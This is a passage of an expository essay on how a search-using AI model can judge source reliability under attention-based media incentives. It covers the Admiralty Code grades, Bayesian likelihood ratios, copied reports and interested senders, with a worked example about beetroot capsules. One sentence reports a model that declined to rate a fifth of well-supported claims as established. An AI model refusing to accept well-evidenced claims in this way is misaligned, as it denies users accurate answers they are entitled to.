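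Some of these numbers might be smaller in other circumstances. Kenya held a disputed presidential election during the period, so political stories attracted unusually many readers. Writers on the old contract also moved away from politics, which helped widen the gap in political coverage. They may have done so because editors rejected stories that duplicated existing ones. If every writer had switched to pay per click, they would have had to compete for the same stories.

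Editors in this study didn't rate accuracy separately. Before deciding whether to publish an article, they gave it a single rating from 1 to 5 for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, without knowing which contract the writer had. The average rating was 0.04 points lower under pay per click, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the statistical uncertainty, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But a livelier style could have raised the ratings and hidden some loss of accuracy, and editors can't easily tell whether a report from a distant town is true.

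Click data influence which stories established outlets follow up. Sen and Yildirim (2015), cited by Capozza and colleagues, found that stories with more clicks at first were more likely to get further coverage. Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022) compared stories of similar newsworthiness and found that those more prominent on social media got more coverage in mainstream news. The effect was larger at outlets that relied more on advertising. Both studies measured how much coverage stories got, not how accurate it was.

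Advertising money also pays for reporting, and newspapers have cut back on reporting when they lost it. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) could study the effect of this loss because Craigslist, a classified advertising site, reached American cities at different times. Papers that had depended most on classified advertisements cut newsroom staff and covered less local politics. After French television began to carry advertisements, French newspapers published less of the content that takes the most journalistic work. Broadcast television similarly reduced local news in American papers.

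Norway is a partial exception. As broadband spread there, newspapers lost print readers and much of their revenue. According to Bhuller and colleagues (2024), local papers cut costs, but they also ran more serious news of a kind other sites were less likely to duplicate, and a smaller share of tabloid content. A paper that can't win general attention may do better with news that nobody else has.

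All of these studies measured staffing, topics or the amount of original reporting. These matter for accuracy indirectly, because an outlet with fewer reporters has to copy more. In 2013, less than a third of the content French online news media produced was original. When most pages are copies or rewrites, an error in one original can spread to many others.

### What engagement ranking does to falsehood

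Platforms could give false stories a larger audience even if publishers made no more errors than before. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) compared true and false stories on Twitter and found that the false ones spread faster. The study mostly concerns what people chose to share. It doesn't isolate the effect of the platform's ranking, and it can't show whether publishers make more errors to get attention.

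Experiments that change the ranking give more mixed results. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed instead of the usual one. Those users spent less time on the platforms, as one would expect if the usual ranking promotes engagement. But they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the usual feed did. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds sharply reduced the content they saw from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, resharing therefore seems to have spread content from untrustworthy sources more than the ranking did.

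Other platforms differ. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) paid people to use one of the two feeds on X (formerly Twitter) and found that the algorithmic feed promoted conservative content and demoted posts from mainstream media. An earlier study of nearly 2 million Twitter users also found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning news sources, but no evidence that it amplified extreme content more than moderate content. In an experiment with 8 million social media users in India, showing posts at random reduced use of the platform by 35 percent and exposure to toxic posts by 27 percent. Exposure fell mainly because people with a strong interest in toxic posts used the platform less. These studies classified posts by politics, source or tone and did not check individual claims.

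Ranking also affects how publishers write. An outlet featured for a day among the top five stories on Yandex News, Russia's largest news aggregator, could gain nearly 380,000 visitors. After a new law made aggregators less likely to feature independent outlets, those outlets began to publish longer articles with longer titles. They had apparently been writing to suit the aggregator. Some publishers may now do the same for AI search.

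A large number of shares or views therefore gives a search-using model no reason to believe a claim. It isn't strong evidence against the claim either, since accurate reports of important events also spread widely.

### Does the source of the money predict errors?

None of the studies described here compares the error rates or reliability ratings of outlets with different sources of income. The case for trusting an outlet less because of its business model alone therefore rests on inference, mostly from experiments in which researchers changed what individual writers earned.

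Those experiments also tested incentives only on people who were already willing to summarise research or report news. Advertising money can also attract people with no interest in either, such as the operators of the Veles websites. Paying for clicks might therefore lower the average accuracy of what is online even if it has little effect on the accuracy of each professional writer.

A fair comparison would have to allow for the size of the outlet. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2015), in *Ideology and Online News*, model news sites that earn money from advertising. Each reader prefers a site that is good and close to their own politics:

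$$u_{ij}=\alpha_j-(\tau_i-\gamma_j)^2+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the quality of site $j$, $\tau_i$ and $\gamma_j$ are the political positions of the reader and the site, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the choice. Quality costs the same however many people read the site. Suppose a fact-checking desk costs $1 million a year and increases visits by 2 percent, and that 1,000 visits bring in $20. The desk would add $2 million in annual revenue at a site with 5 billion visits a year, but only $20,000 at a site with 50 million.

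In this model, a few large sites invest heavily in quality because they depend on advertising. Quality here means anything that readers of all political views appreciate, which might be speed as much as accuracy, so the model shows only that advertising and good reporting can go together. They did at American newspapers, which as a group earned roughly two to five times as much from advertisers as from readers every year from 1956 to 2012, a period that includes the publication of the Pentagon Papers. But those advertisers paid for space in a whole newspaper, which put less pressure on each story than payment by the click does.

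Subscriptions seem to reward somewhat different work than attention does. Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer (2026) used random variation in when readers of a news site reached its paywall, and found that people were very willing to pay for news about subjects such as local politics and public health. Engagement data badly underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) found that polarising content at a European newspaper attracted attention but didn't lead to more subscriptions, and that around elections it reduced the number of subscribers. But subscribers can also pay for slant that matches their politics, and some keep paying only because cancelling is a nuisance.

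Public funding has its own problems. Italian public television moved to the right because the government changed after the 2001 election, so viewers who relied on it got a different version of the news. Public broadcasters can also mislead without any political pressure. The University of Mannheim describes a study by Ciccone and Rusche (2025) of how the German public broadcaster ZDF covered the DAX, Germany's main share index. During the study period, the DAX rose from 11,481 to 16,000 points, while a fictitious index based on the movements ZDF reported fell to 5,845. Each report could have been correct, and a regular viewer could still have concluded that German shares had fallen sharply.

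Outlets funded by donations depend on people who, like a politically minded owner, may have strong views about what the outlets should publish. How often this affects the outlets' accuracy is a separate empirical question.

ZDF's case shows that an outlet without advertising isn't necessarily balanced. Journalists everywhere tend to find bad news more newsworthy than good news, so a model that discounted only outlets with advertisements would not correct for this bias in the others.

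### Where the damage falls

Models should discount headlines most, because the incentive to attract attention acts most directly on what people see before they decide whether to click. Serra-Garcia examined real online headlines about the eight research articles in her experiment. About 60 percent of news headlines accurately described something in the research, compared with 50 percent of blog headlines and 31 percent of tweets. Most of the rest were new material on the general topic, and outright misdescriptions made up 4 percent or less. An attention-seeking headline is therefore more likely to be uninformative than false, and a model usually loses little by ignoring it.

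Competing for attention also affects which details and subjects get reported. The details that articles leave out are often the ones that limit a claim, such as who took part in a study. Across a whole site, popular subjects displace local and less exciting ones. A model shouldn't treat the absence of a caveat as a sign that nobody had doubts, or the number of articles on a subject as a measure of its importance. Framing also becomes less accurate, particularly when a writer turns a finding into advice, but the evidence on negative wording is less consistent.

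When professional writers work from a source that others can check, competition for attention seems to affect the accuracy of the stated facts least. As with slanted reports, a model can trust the figures in such an article more than the headline, unless the publisher has a record of making things up.

A filter for false statements would miss much of this damage. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that vaccine-sceptical posts not flagged as misinformation reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged posts did, because so many more people saw them.

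Judging each page separately also makes sense because pages from the same outlet differ so much. In a study of hard news from the 100 most visited American outlets in 2019, about a third of the variation in slant was between outlets, and the rest was between articles from the same outlet. Accuracy may not follow the same pattern.

In the beetroot case, the model could accept the tabloid's report that a trial took place and that the capsules did well in it. It should ignore the headline's claim that they are as good as tablets, and look elsewhere for the number of volunteers and the outside opinion. In Serra-Garcia's experiment, readers who went on to the research materials learned more than those who stopped at the summary. A model can take that step every time with one more search, though most people don't.

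## How do intelligence services grade sources, and does the grading work?

Intelligence officers also work from reports they often can't check, sent by people who may have their own motives. During the Second World War, the Naval Intelligence Division of the Admiralty, which ran Britain's Royal Navy, developed the Admiralty Code, a short code for grading such reports. Ewen Montagu, a wartime member of the division, credited its director, John Godfrey, with the idea. NATO and the US Army later adopted the code. Police forces and companies that track computer attacks now use it too, according to *Source Reliability*, a manual for analysts of such attacks.

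These are the US Army's definitions of the letter for the source and the number for the report, slightly shortened:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: logical, fits other information, and independent sources agree |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid information so far | 2 | Probably true: logical and fits other information, but unconfirmed |
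| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, some valid information so far | 3 | Possibly true: reasonably logical, agrees with some other information, unconfirmed |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid information so far | 4 | Doubtful: possible but not logical, no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: not logical, and other information contradicts it |
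| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The rules require graders to choose the letter and the number separately. For example, a trusted informant's implausible story could get an A5, and a known liar's well-supported story could get an E1. In the US Army's scales, as Samet (1975) explains in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, the letter estimates how often the source's reports turn out to be true. The number estimates how likely the reported fact is, given all the other information available. The number doesn't take the source into account, so anyone who reads "B2" still has to combine the two ratings.

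This makes the rule sensible but hard to follow. If the report is the only information about an event, the grader has only the source to go on. The number should then usually be 6, but the grader may be tempted to decide that a good source's report is probably true.

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgement, although they look like the lowest grades. A source graded F may be new and turn out to be excellent. Software that converted the letters A to F into scores from 5 to 0 would rank every newcomer below every known liar. People make a similar mistake. When Samet asked army captains which numbers they would expect on reports from a source graded F, those who saw a link between the two scales thought a 5 (improbable) about twice as likely as a 2 (probably true).

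### Grading the beetroot pages

The beetroot pages contain the claim that the capsules did as well as a standard tablet in the trial, and the broader claim that capsules are as good as tablets in general. The man on medication wants to know whether the broader claim is true.

The news agency gets a B. Most of its reports are accurate, but an A requires a history of complete reliability, which an agency publishing hundreds of stories a day is unlikely to have. Its description of the trial gets a 2 because it is plausible but none of the other pages independently confirms it.

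The tabloid gets a C for mixing accurate facts with doubtful headlines. Its claim that a beetroot pill is as good as tablets gets a 3, because one small trial supports it but nobody has confirmed it. Another grader might choose a 4, since the definitions don't specify what counts as "reasonably logical".

The video host gets an F, assuming nobody has checked the channel's earlier videos, because a large audience doesn't show that a source has been accurate. The claim about tablets still gets a 3, because a stranger repeating it doesn't make it less likely. The host's own addition, that doctors would prefer viewers not to know, gets a 5, since the agency quoted a cardiologist who discussed the trial openly.

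Suppose the capsule company's earlier posts often exaggerated what its products could do but sometimes described research correctly. The company gets a D for reliability. If its description of the trial matches the agency's, that description gets the same 2 for credibility. A grader who let the reliability grade influence the credibility grade might write D4 instead, and a model might then ignore the only page that links to the researchers' paper.

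It would also be a mistake to give the claim about tablets a 1 because four pages make it, since a 1 requires independent sources and all four pages rely on the same volunteers. Samet points out a related weakness in the scale, which ranks "confirmed by other sources" above "probably true". If several sources repeat the same highly improbable story, it doesn't obviously deserve the higher grade.

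### How officers assign and read the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied reports from a US Army field exercise. As Samet describes their results, fewer than half of the reports carried both a letter and a number. When both were present, they had the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87 percent of cases. B2 accounted for 74 percent of the grades.

Irwin and Mandel (2019) suggest that B2 is a comfortable grade for someone who may have to defend it later, because it is positive without seeming overconfident.

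The matching ranks don't prove that officers broke the rule, because reliable sources usually send true reports and two separate judgements would often agree. But the other 30 possible grades together made up only 13 percent of the total, and it seems unlikely that so few reports were better or worse than their source's record.

Officers also had more trouble with the number than with the letter. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's model answers. The letters differed about 15 percent of the time and the numbers 49 percent. Giving officers a flow chart of simple questions didn't help.

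Samet tested 37 army captains near the end of a similar course, in two sessions two weeks apart. Only ten treated the letter and the number as independent. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a C source would most often send information rated 3. When Samet asked whether they could judge the two separately, 24 of the 37 said no.

In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy would attack one of two camps. They had a report about each, perhaps one graded A3 and the other C1, and had to decide which attack was more likely. They chose the report with the better number about three quarters of the time. In another task, they estimated the chance that a report with a given grade was true. On average, they gave A1 a 96 percent chance, E1 75 percent, A5 38 percent and E5 14 percent. Worsening the letter by two steps had about the same effect as worsening the number by one.

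The captains largely agreed on how to rank the grades. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they disagreed widely about what each grade meant. Some thought a report from a "fairly reliable" source had a 40 percent chance of being true, while others put it at 80 percent. Their estimates for "possibly true" had the same range. Two readers of a C3 report could therefore agree that it was better than a D4 and still disagree about whether to act on it.

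Individual captains weren't always consistent either. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that captains' choices between camps and their probability estimates were inconsistent or ambiguous in about a third of cases. An inconsistent captain might choose the camp with the A3 report but give C1 the higher probability. In the ambiguous cases, a captain gave both grades the same probability, so rounding may explain some of them.

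### When the letter and the number disagree

The two-part grade is most useful when one part is high and the other low, because a single grade would hide the difference. Mandel and colleagues (2023) ran two small experiments, with 57 participants in total, in which intelligence analysts judged how likely information with various grades was to be accurate. The analysts judged some of the grades twice, and their answers were more consistent for grades like A1 and E5 than for mixed grades like A5 and E1, which suggests that mixed grades confuse people.

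Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with larger groups of 74 analysts from Canada and Britain and 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades with no report attached. For each grade, they rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy the information would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of these questions twice. This time, people's answers were most consistent for partly matching grades such as A3 and C1. The analysts' answers were least consistent when the letter and the number matched completely.

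The two studies disagree largely because they used different formulas. People tend to rate A1 near the top of the scale and E5 near the bottom. The 2023 study's formula favoured ratings near the ends, while the newer study's formula slightly penalised them. When Kelly and colleagues applied their formula to the older data, the original pattern disappeared.

A fairer comparison uses grades that people rate near the middle, whether or not their letter and number match. In the older data, answers about C3 were significantly steadier than answers about E1, but not significantly steadier than answers about A5. Mixed grades may make judgements less steady, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

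Both studies give clearer evidence about how people combine the letter and the number. In Kelly and colleagues' experiments, a better letter and a better number each raised every rating, and the number made more difference when the source was reliable. People gave the two roughly equal weight when judging accuracy, although the analysts rated E1 slightly more accurate than A5. Samet's captains had relied much more on the number, perhaps because they were imagining a specific attack rather than looking at grades alone.

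The wording of the question also mattered. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, people gave more weight to the letter, even though the question wasn't about the source. A designer who wants a model to judge a claim might therefore do better to ask how likely the claim is to be accurate, but this would need testing on models.

The analysts and the public gave similar answers, although 62 percent of the analysts knew the scales, compared with 13 percent of the public. Training may make little difference, or the analysts may not have used the scales often enough to become good at it.

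Replacing the letter grade with an exact figure wouldn't solve every problem. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 army image interpreters reports from sources whose reliability they knew. They were generally less confident in their conclusions than a Bayesian calculation would justify, but the gap shrank as reliability fell, and with the least reliable sources they were usually too confident. They seemed to decide what a report would mean if it were true and then scale that down by the source's reliability. This shortcut is least accurate for striking reports from unreliable sources, and attention-funded publishers produce many such reports.

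These experiments show how consistently people assign and interpret the grades, but they didn't measure whether B2 reports turn out to be true more often than C3 reports. Consistency is necessary for a useful scale, though everyone could agree on a wrong grade. Grading a report also doesn't help if the people who use it ignore the grade. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier tests of a well-known technique for comparing hypotheses assumed perfectly accurate evidence. Their own test used evidence that varied in both reliability and credibility.

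### Probabilities instead of labels

Irwin and Mandel mainly criticise the grades for hiding subjective judgements. "Usually reliable" doesn't specify how often a source is right. The definitions mention authenticity, competence and past record, but give no rule for grading a competent source with a poor record. One officer might give a source a B on a hunch and another after checking fifty of its reports, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. Irwin and Mandel propose numerical probabilities, context-specific guidance and a list of questions for analysts to ask.

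Samet had already recommended something similar. Each report would get a single probability of being true, based on everything known about it, including its source. The service would also keep a separate record of each source's reliability, perhaps with different figures for different subjects. Having a figure for each subject would suit the web, where a newspaper can cover parliament very well and nutrition poorly.

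A probability is useful only if it is roughly right, meaning that about 70 percent of the reports that officers grade at 70 percent should turn out to be true. Samet expected this to be difficult and suggested training officers with feedback on their performance.

Merging the letter and the number into one percentage also loses information. If an informant turns out to be a fraud, a reader who has only "70 percent" can't tell how much of that figure depended on trusting the informant. With a B2, the reader can change the B to an E and keep the 2, provided that the original grader judged the two separately.

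Icard's *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) classifies messages with descriptive categories. According to Kelly and colleagues, it classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false. This separates a liar from someone who makes honest mistakes, whereas both could get an E under the Admiralty Code. But it is often harder to find out whether a source lied than whether it was wrong. Kelly and colleagues suggest testing such alternatives against the existing code.

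The short code has advantages. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* explains that an analyst who sees B2 knows, before reading the report, that the source has a strong record and that the information fits other reporting but nobody has independently confirmed it. Often one person grades a report and another uses it, so a shared shorthand saves both time. Officers already skip many two-character grades, so they are unlikely to write a paragraph of explanation instead. Samet's captains mostly agreed on the ranking, so the code may be good enough for deciding which report to follow up first.

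*Source Reliability* defends the code more modestly, as a prompt for review rather than as mathematics. Choosing a letter at least makes the grader think about where the report came from, even if readers interpret the letter differently.

Brevity matters much less for software. A search system can easily store a probability for each publisher, the number of checked reports behind that probability and a sentence of explanation, so it has little reason to reduce them to a letter grade.

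### From informants to websites

Three parts of the code carry over well to web pages: judging the publisher and the claim separately, accepting only independent agreement as confirmation, and distinguishing "unknown" from "bad". The grades will help only if the model uses them when it writes its answer.

The letter is harder to transfer because it depends on the source's record. An intelligence service can sometimes find out whether an informant's earlier reports were right. Nobody has checked most websites this way, so an honest grader would have to give them an F. A system that treats F like E will ignore a careful new local news site, while one that treats F like C lets publishers with bad records easily escape them by moving to a new web address. With an unknown publisher, it makes more sense to rely on what the page offers, such as a link to a paper that the model can read.

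A site can also keep its name after the people who earned its record have left. After Sinclair bought local television stations, their coverage moved to the right. Someone can buy the lapsed web address of a respected newspaper and publish anything there. A website's letter grade therefore needs a date, and a change of owner should trigger a new assessment.

The code does not separately record a source's motive or its access, which is whether it was in a position to know. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, written for people who investigate with public information, explains that a reliable source without direct access can be sincerely wrong, and that one with access and a strong motive to deceive can mislead very precisely. Some graders consider access when choosing the letter, and the definition in *Source Reliability* includes it. But access and motive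 both vary from claim to claim, and the capsule company would get the same letter for a post about beetroot as for one about a rail strike.

It isn't always clear which source the letter should describe, either. In intelligence work, it normally describes the informant, not the officer who writes down the informant's account. Many web pages, like the officer, pass on what someone else reported, and the tabloid's C rates how well it usually does that. The researchers who measured the volunteers' blood pressure are the equivalent of the informant, and a model has to open their paper to find out who they are and who funded the trial. If the capsule company paid for it, none of the four letters would show that.

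## How far should a report from an interested source move a belief?

The Admiralty grades leave readers to combine a judgement of the source with a judgement of the claim, and army captains did this in very different ways. Probability theory has an exact rule for it, which bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman. If $C$ is the claim and $R$ is the report, then

$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\text{not }C\mid R)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid \text{not }C)}$$

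The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds that the claim is true after the report. They equal the prior odds (the odds before the report) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

In this formula, a source's motive matters only if it changes how often the source would make the report when the claim is true or when it is false. A company that would print a claim 90 percent of the time whether or not it is true has a ratio of 1, so its report should not change a reader's belief. A company with the same motive but a strict regulator might print the claim 90 percent of the time if it is true and 10 percent if it is false. Its ratio is 9, so its report is good evidence.

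People seem to consider a source's interests when deciding how far to believe it. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how language models handle persuasion, cites research in which people trusted scientific findings less after learning that a private company had paid for them. It also cites recent work in which a Bayesian model that accounts for the adviser's aims best described how much people discounted advice.

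### A worked example

Suppose the man with high blood pressure has heard that beetroot capsules worked as well as a standard tablet in a trial. He asks a search-using model whether any trial found this. Before searching, the model assigns a 20 percent probability that one did. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| What the model finds | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
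|---|---|---|---|---|
| A news agency reports the result | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 80% |
| A tabloid reports the result | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 33% |
| Three tabloids report it after separate enquiries | 0.216 | 0.027 | 8 | 67% |
| Three tabloids report it, but two copied the first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 33% |
| A tabloid reports that the capsules failed | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 2% |

The agency's report multiplies the odds of 0.25 by 16, which gives odds of 4, or a probability of 80 percent. The tabloid would print the story more often if it were true, but it would also print it fairly often if it were false, so its report only doubles the odds. Three tabloids that each made their own enquiries would double the odds three times. If two of them copied the first, those two reports would add nothing.

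The same figures show how far a source's silence should move the model's belief. The tabloid would print nothing about the trial 37 percent of the time if the claim were true and 40 percent if it were false, so its silence lowers the belief only slightly, to 19 percent. The agency would not report the result 20 percent of the time if it were real and 95 percent if it weren't. If the model is sure its search would have found an agency report, not finding one lowers its belief to 5 percent.

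### From the trial to the tablets

The man really wants to know whether he can stop taking his tablets, and a report of a trial is only indirect evidence about that. Johnson gives the formula for this kind of two-step inference. If $D$ is the event that the source reports, and $H$ is what the reader wants to know, then

$$P(R\mid H)=P(R\mid D)\,P(D\mid H)+P(R\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D\mid H)$$

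The formula assumes that the source reacts only to the event. Suppose a trial with forty volunteers would find the capsules as good as tablets 60 percent of the time if they were, and 20 percent of the time by chance if they weren't. The probability of the agency's report would then be 50 percent if the capsules were as good and 20 percent if they weren't. The report's ratio is 16 for what the trial found, but only 2.5 for whether the capsules are as good as tablets. The tabloid's ratio likewise falls from 2 to 1.3. If the model began with a 5 percent belief that the capsules are as good, the agency's report would raise it to only about 12 percent.

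The image interpreters' shortcut of multiplying the odds by the source's reliability goes badly wrong at this step. In one of Johnson's problems, an urn held either 95 red balls and 5 blue ones or the reverse. An agent who told the truth 60 percent of the time said that a ball drawn from it was red. Seeing a red ball would have made the mostly red urn 19 times as likely as the mostly blue one. The agent's report makes it only 1.4 times as likely, but the shortcut gives 11.4.

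### Reports against interest

A tabloid's report that beetroot capsules failed is stronger evidence than the same tabloid's report that they worked. A story about a failed pill attracts fewer readers than one about a pill that works, so an editor who prints it probably has a reason to think it is true.

A simple model from Gentzkow and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an outlet's reporters are right 80 percent of the time about whether a remedy works. The outlet prints all their good news and turns half of their bad news into good news. It then prints good news 90 percent of the time if the remedy works and 60 percent if it doesn't, so good news favors the remedy by only 1.5 to 1. It prints bad news 10 percent of the time if the remedy works and 40 percent if it doesn't, so bad news counts 4 to 1 against the remedy. Bad news from an honest outlet with the same reporters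 would be equally strong evidence, because the biased outlet suppresses some bad news but never invents any.

When a question has many possible answers, the discount depends on which answer the source gives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}-\log\nu(v\mid y)$$

Here $r$ is how often the source is right, and $\nu(v\mid y)$ is how often it gives the answer $v$ when it is wrong and the truth is $y$. Suppose there are five possible figures for the death toll after a flood, and a newspaper prints the right one 70 percent of the time. If it makes all four possible errors equally often, it is about nine times as likely to print a figure when that figure is right as when a particular other figure is right. If instead nine out of ten of its errors are the highest figure and the rest are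 spread evenly, the ratio for the highest figure drops to 2.6, while the ratio for one of the lower figures against another rises to 70. A single trust score for each source is therefore correct only if the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, and the errors of an attention-funded source probably aren't.

A model has to work out the source's interest for each claim. Debunking a popular remedy can attract plenty of readers, and a site that specialises in exposing health fads profits from a headline like "Beetroot pill is a dud". A company may also admit a small fault to make a larger claim more convincing.

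### Witnesses who may be guessing

In these calculations, the reader knows how reliable the source is. Philosophers have also studied witnesses whose reliability is in doubt. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, names Erik Olsson, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann among those who worked out when agreement between such witnesses counts as real corroboration. In a common version of the problem, a witness is either reliable and tells the truth, or unreliable and makes claims regardless of whether they are true.

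Suppose the video host has an even chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable host would endorse an exciting claim 80 percent of the time, whether or not it is true. The chance of an endorsement is then 90 percent if the claim is true and 40 percent if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 2.25 raises a 20 percent belief to 36 percent. The endorsement also lowers the chance that this host is reliable from 50 to 20 percent, because unreliable hosts endorse unlikely, exciting claims much more often than reliable ones do.

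If a second host with the same characteristics independently endorses the claim, belief in the claim rises to 56 percent, and the chance that each host is reliable recovers to 31 percent. Agreement is evidence about the sources as well as the claim. This helps in judging websites without a track record, but it makes copying more harmful, because a site that copies another can make both look reliable.

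### Counting origins instead of pages

Text alone can't always show whether two reports are independent. Bara proves this with two sources that are each right 70 percent of the time and make the same statement, which had an even chance of being true before they reported it. If the second source copied the first, the statement has a 70 percent chance of being true. If they found out separately, the chance is about 84.5 percent. The wording can be identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the wording must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

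Bara also tested the effect of ignoring this problem. A small language model estimated the revenue of fictional companies from short memos, and a program combined the estimates as if they were independent. With one estimate, the true revenue fell inside the program's 95 percent range 94 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, this fell to 26 percent because the range had become far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, it was 93 percent, so combining many estimates did no harm when each had its own origin.

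Software that removed similar-looking reports was a poor substitute for knowing the reports' origins. The average number of groups the software found changed by about 1.4 when the reports presented the same evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of origins changed fourfold.

Reports with a common origin can still add something. Two journalists who read the same long research paper may notice different things, and the second can correct a mistake by the first. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, Bara gives the number of independent reports that $m$ related ones are worth:

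$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is 0 for independent reports and 1 for exact copies. Bara first estimated it at 0.33 for the revenue memos, which would make 32 reports worth about three independent reports. The true equivalent was lower because the language model tended to repeat its reading mistakes.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, did a similar calculation for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3, 1.7, 1.3 or 1 independent reports, depending on how closely their errors were related. The researchers then told language models to count each source once. This improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were copies and worsened them when the reports' errors were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the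 right answers without the instruction. When they were given it and the errors were independent, both models followed it exactly and were typically off by 21 percentage points.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) notes that mistaking a relayed report for a new observation counts the same evidence twice, while the opposite mistake discards evidence. Doubt about whether an observation is correct should be handled separately from doubt about whether it is new.

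The three tabloids show how to handle the second doubt. If the model thinks there is an even chance that two of them copied the first, its belief should be 38 percent. That is much closer to the 33 percent for copying than to the 67 percent for separate enquiries, because three tabloids agree far more often when two of them copy. When sources are known to borrow from each other, their agreement is therefore partly evidence of borrowing.

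Whether two sources are independent also depends on the claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. The news agency and the capsule company rely on the same forty volunteers for the trial result, but only the agency interviewed a cardiologist. Having many competent readers doesn't solve the problem of shared evidence. Bara cites a model of juries by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which all the jurors judge the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding good jurors won't produce the right verdict.

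Language models vary widely in how well they notice a common origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of five pages about invented subjects. In 100 of these sets, all the pages depended on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post by someone who admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini, an old, cheap model, presented the claim as established in 96 percent of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29 percent. Five stronger models did so in 5 percent or fewer. But when the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which page cited which, just three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus) clearly distinguished one origin from two.

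Some models were too skeptical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted a claim with a weak origin, but it also declined to rate 21 percent of the well-supported claims as established. Giving GPT-4o-mini a map of the citations helped little, and it still accepted 22 of 30 weak claims. It accepted none when the researchers told it what the map meant. A search system could therefore trace the origins of claims in a separate step and pass the conclusion to the model that writes the answer.

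### True stories, badly chosen

A source that prints only true reports can still mislead a reader who ignores how it chose them. Suppose a country has 50 police districts, and crime rises in 35 of them if it is generally rising and in 15 if it is generally falling. A reader who starts with no opinion picks three districts at random and finds that crime rose in all three. That result is about 14 times more likely if crime is generally rising than if it is generally falling, so the reader should be about 93 percent sure that it is rising.

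If the reader learns about the three districts from a website that prints only alarming crime figures, the likelihood ratio is 1, because the website could find three districts with rising crime whatever the national trend. The reader should still have no opinion about the country, even though every figure is correct. Someone who lives in one of the three districts has still learned something useful.

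The same website could provide strong evidence if it published enough reports. If crime were generally falling, it would be rising in only fifteen districts, so reports of rising crime in twenty different districts would show that it was not generally falling. A model should therefore estimate how many alarming reports an outlet could have published even if things were going well. A newspaper covering a country of 60 million people could usually find more than it has room to print.

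Gentzkow and colleagues point out that, for some decisions, the best source is one that always picks the facts most favourable to one side. Someone deciding whether a drug is too dangerous to take may learn more from a website that collects every reported side effect than from a balanced summary, as long as they know how many people took the drug.

### What interested sources can be expected to reveal

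Economists have studied what happens when sources know that readers discount what they say. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In this model, the sender reveals only a broad range within which the truth lies.

Suppose a remedy's benefit is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Only the manufacturer knows the value, and it wants customers to think the benefit is 10 points higher than it is. If customers believed the exact figure it reported, the manufacturer would add 10 to the true value. Customers who expected this would subtract 10, the manufacturer would add more, and customers would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

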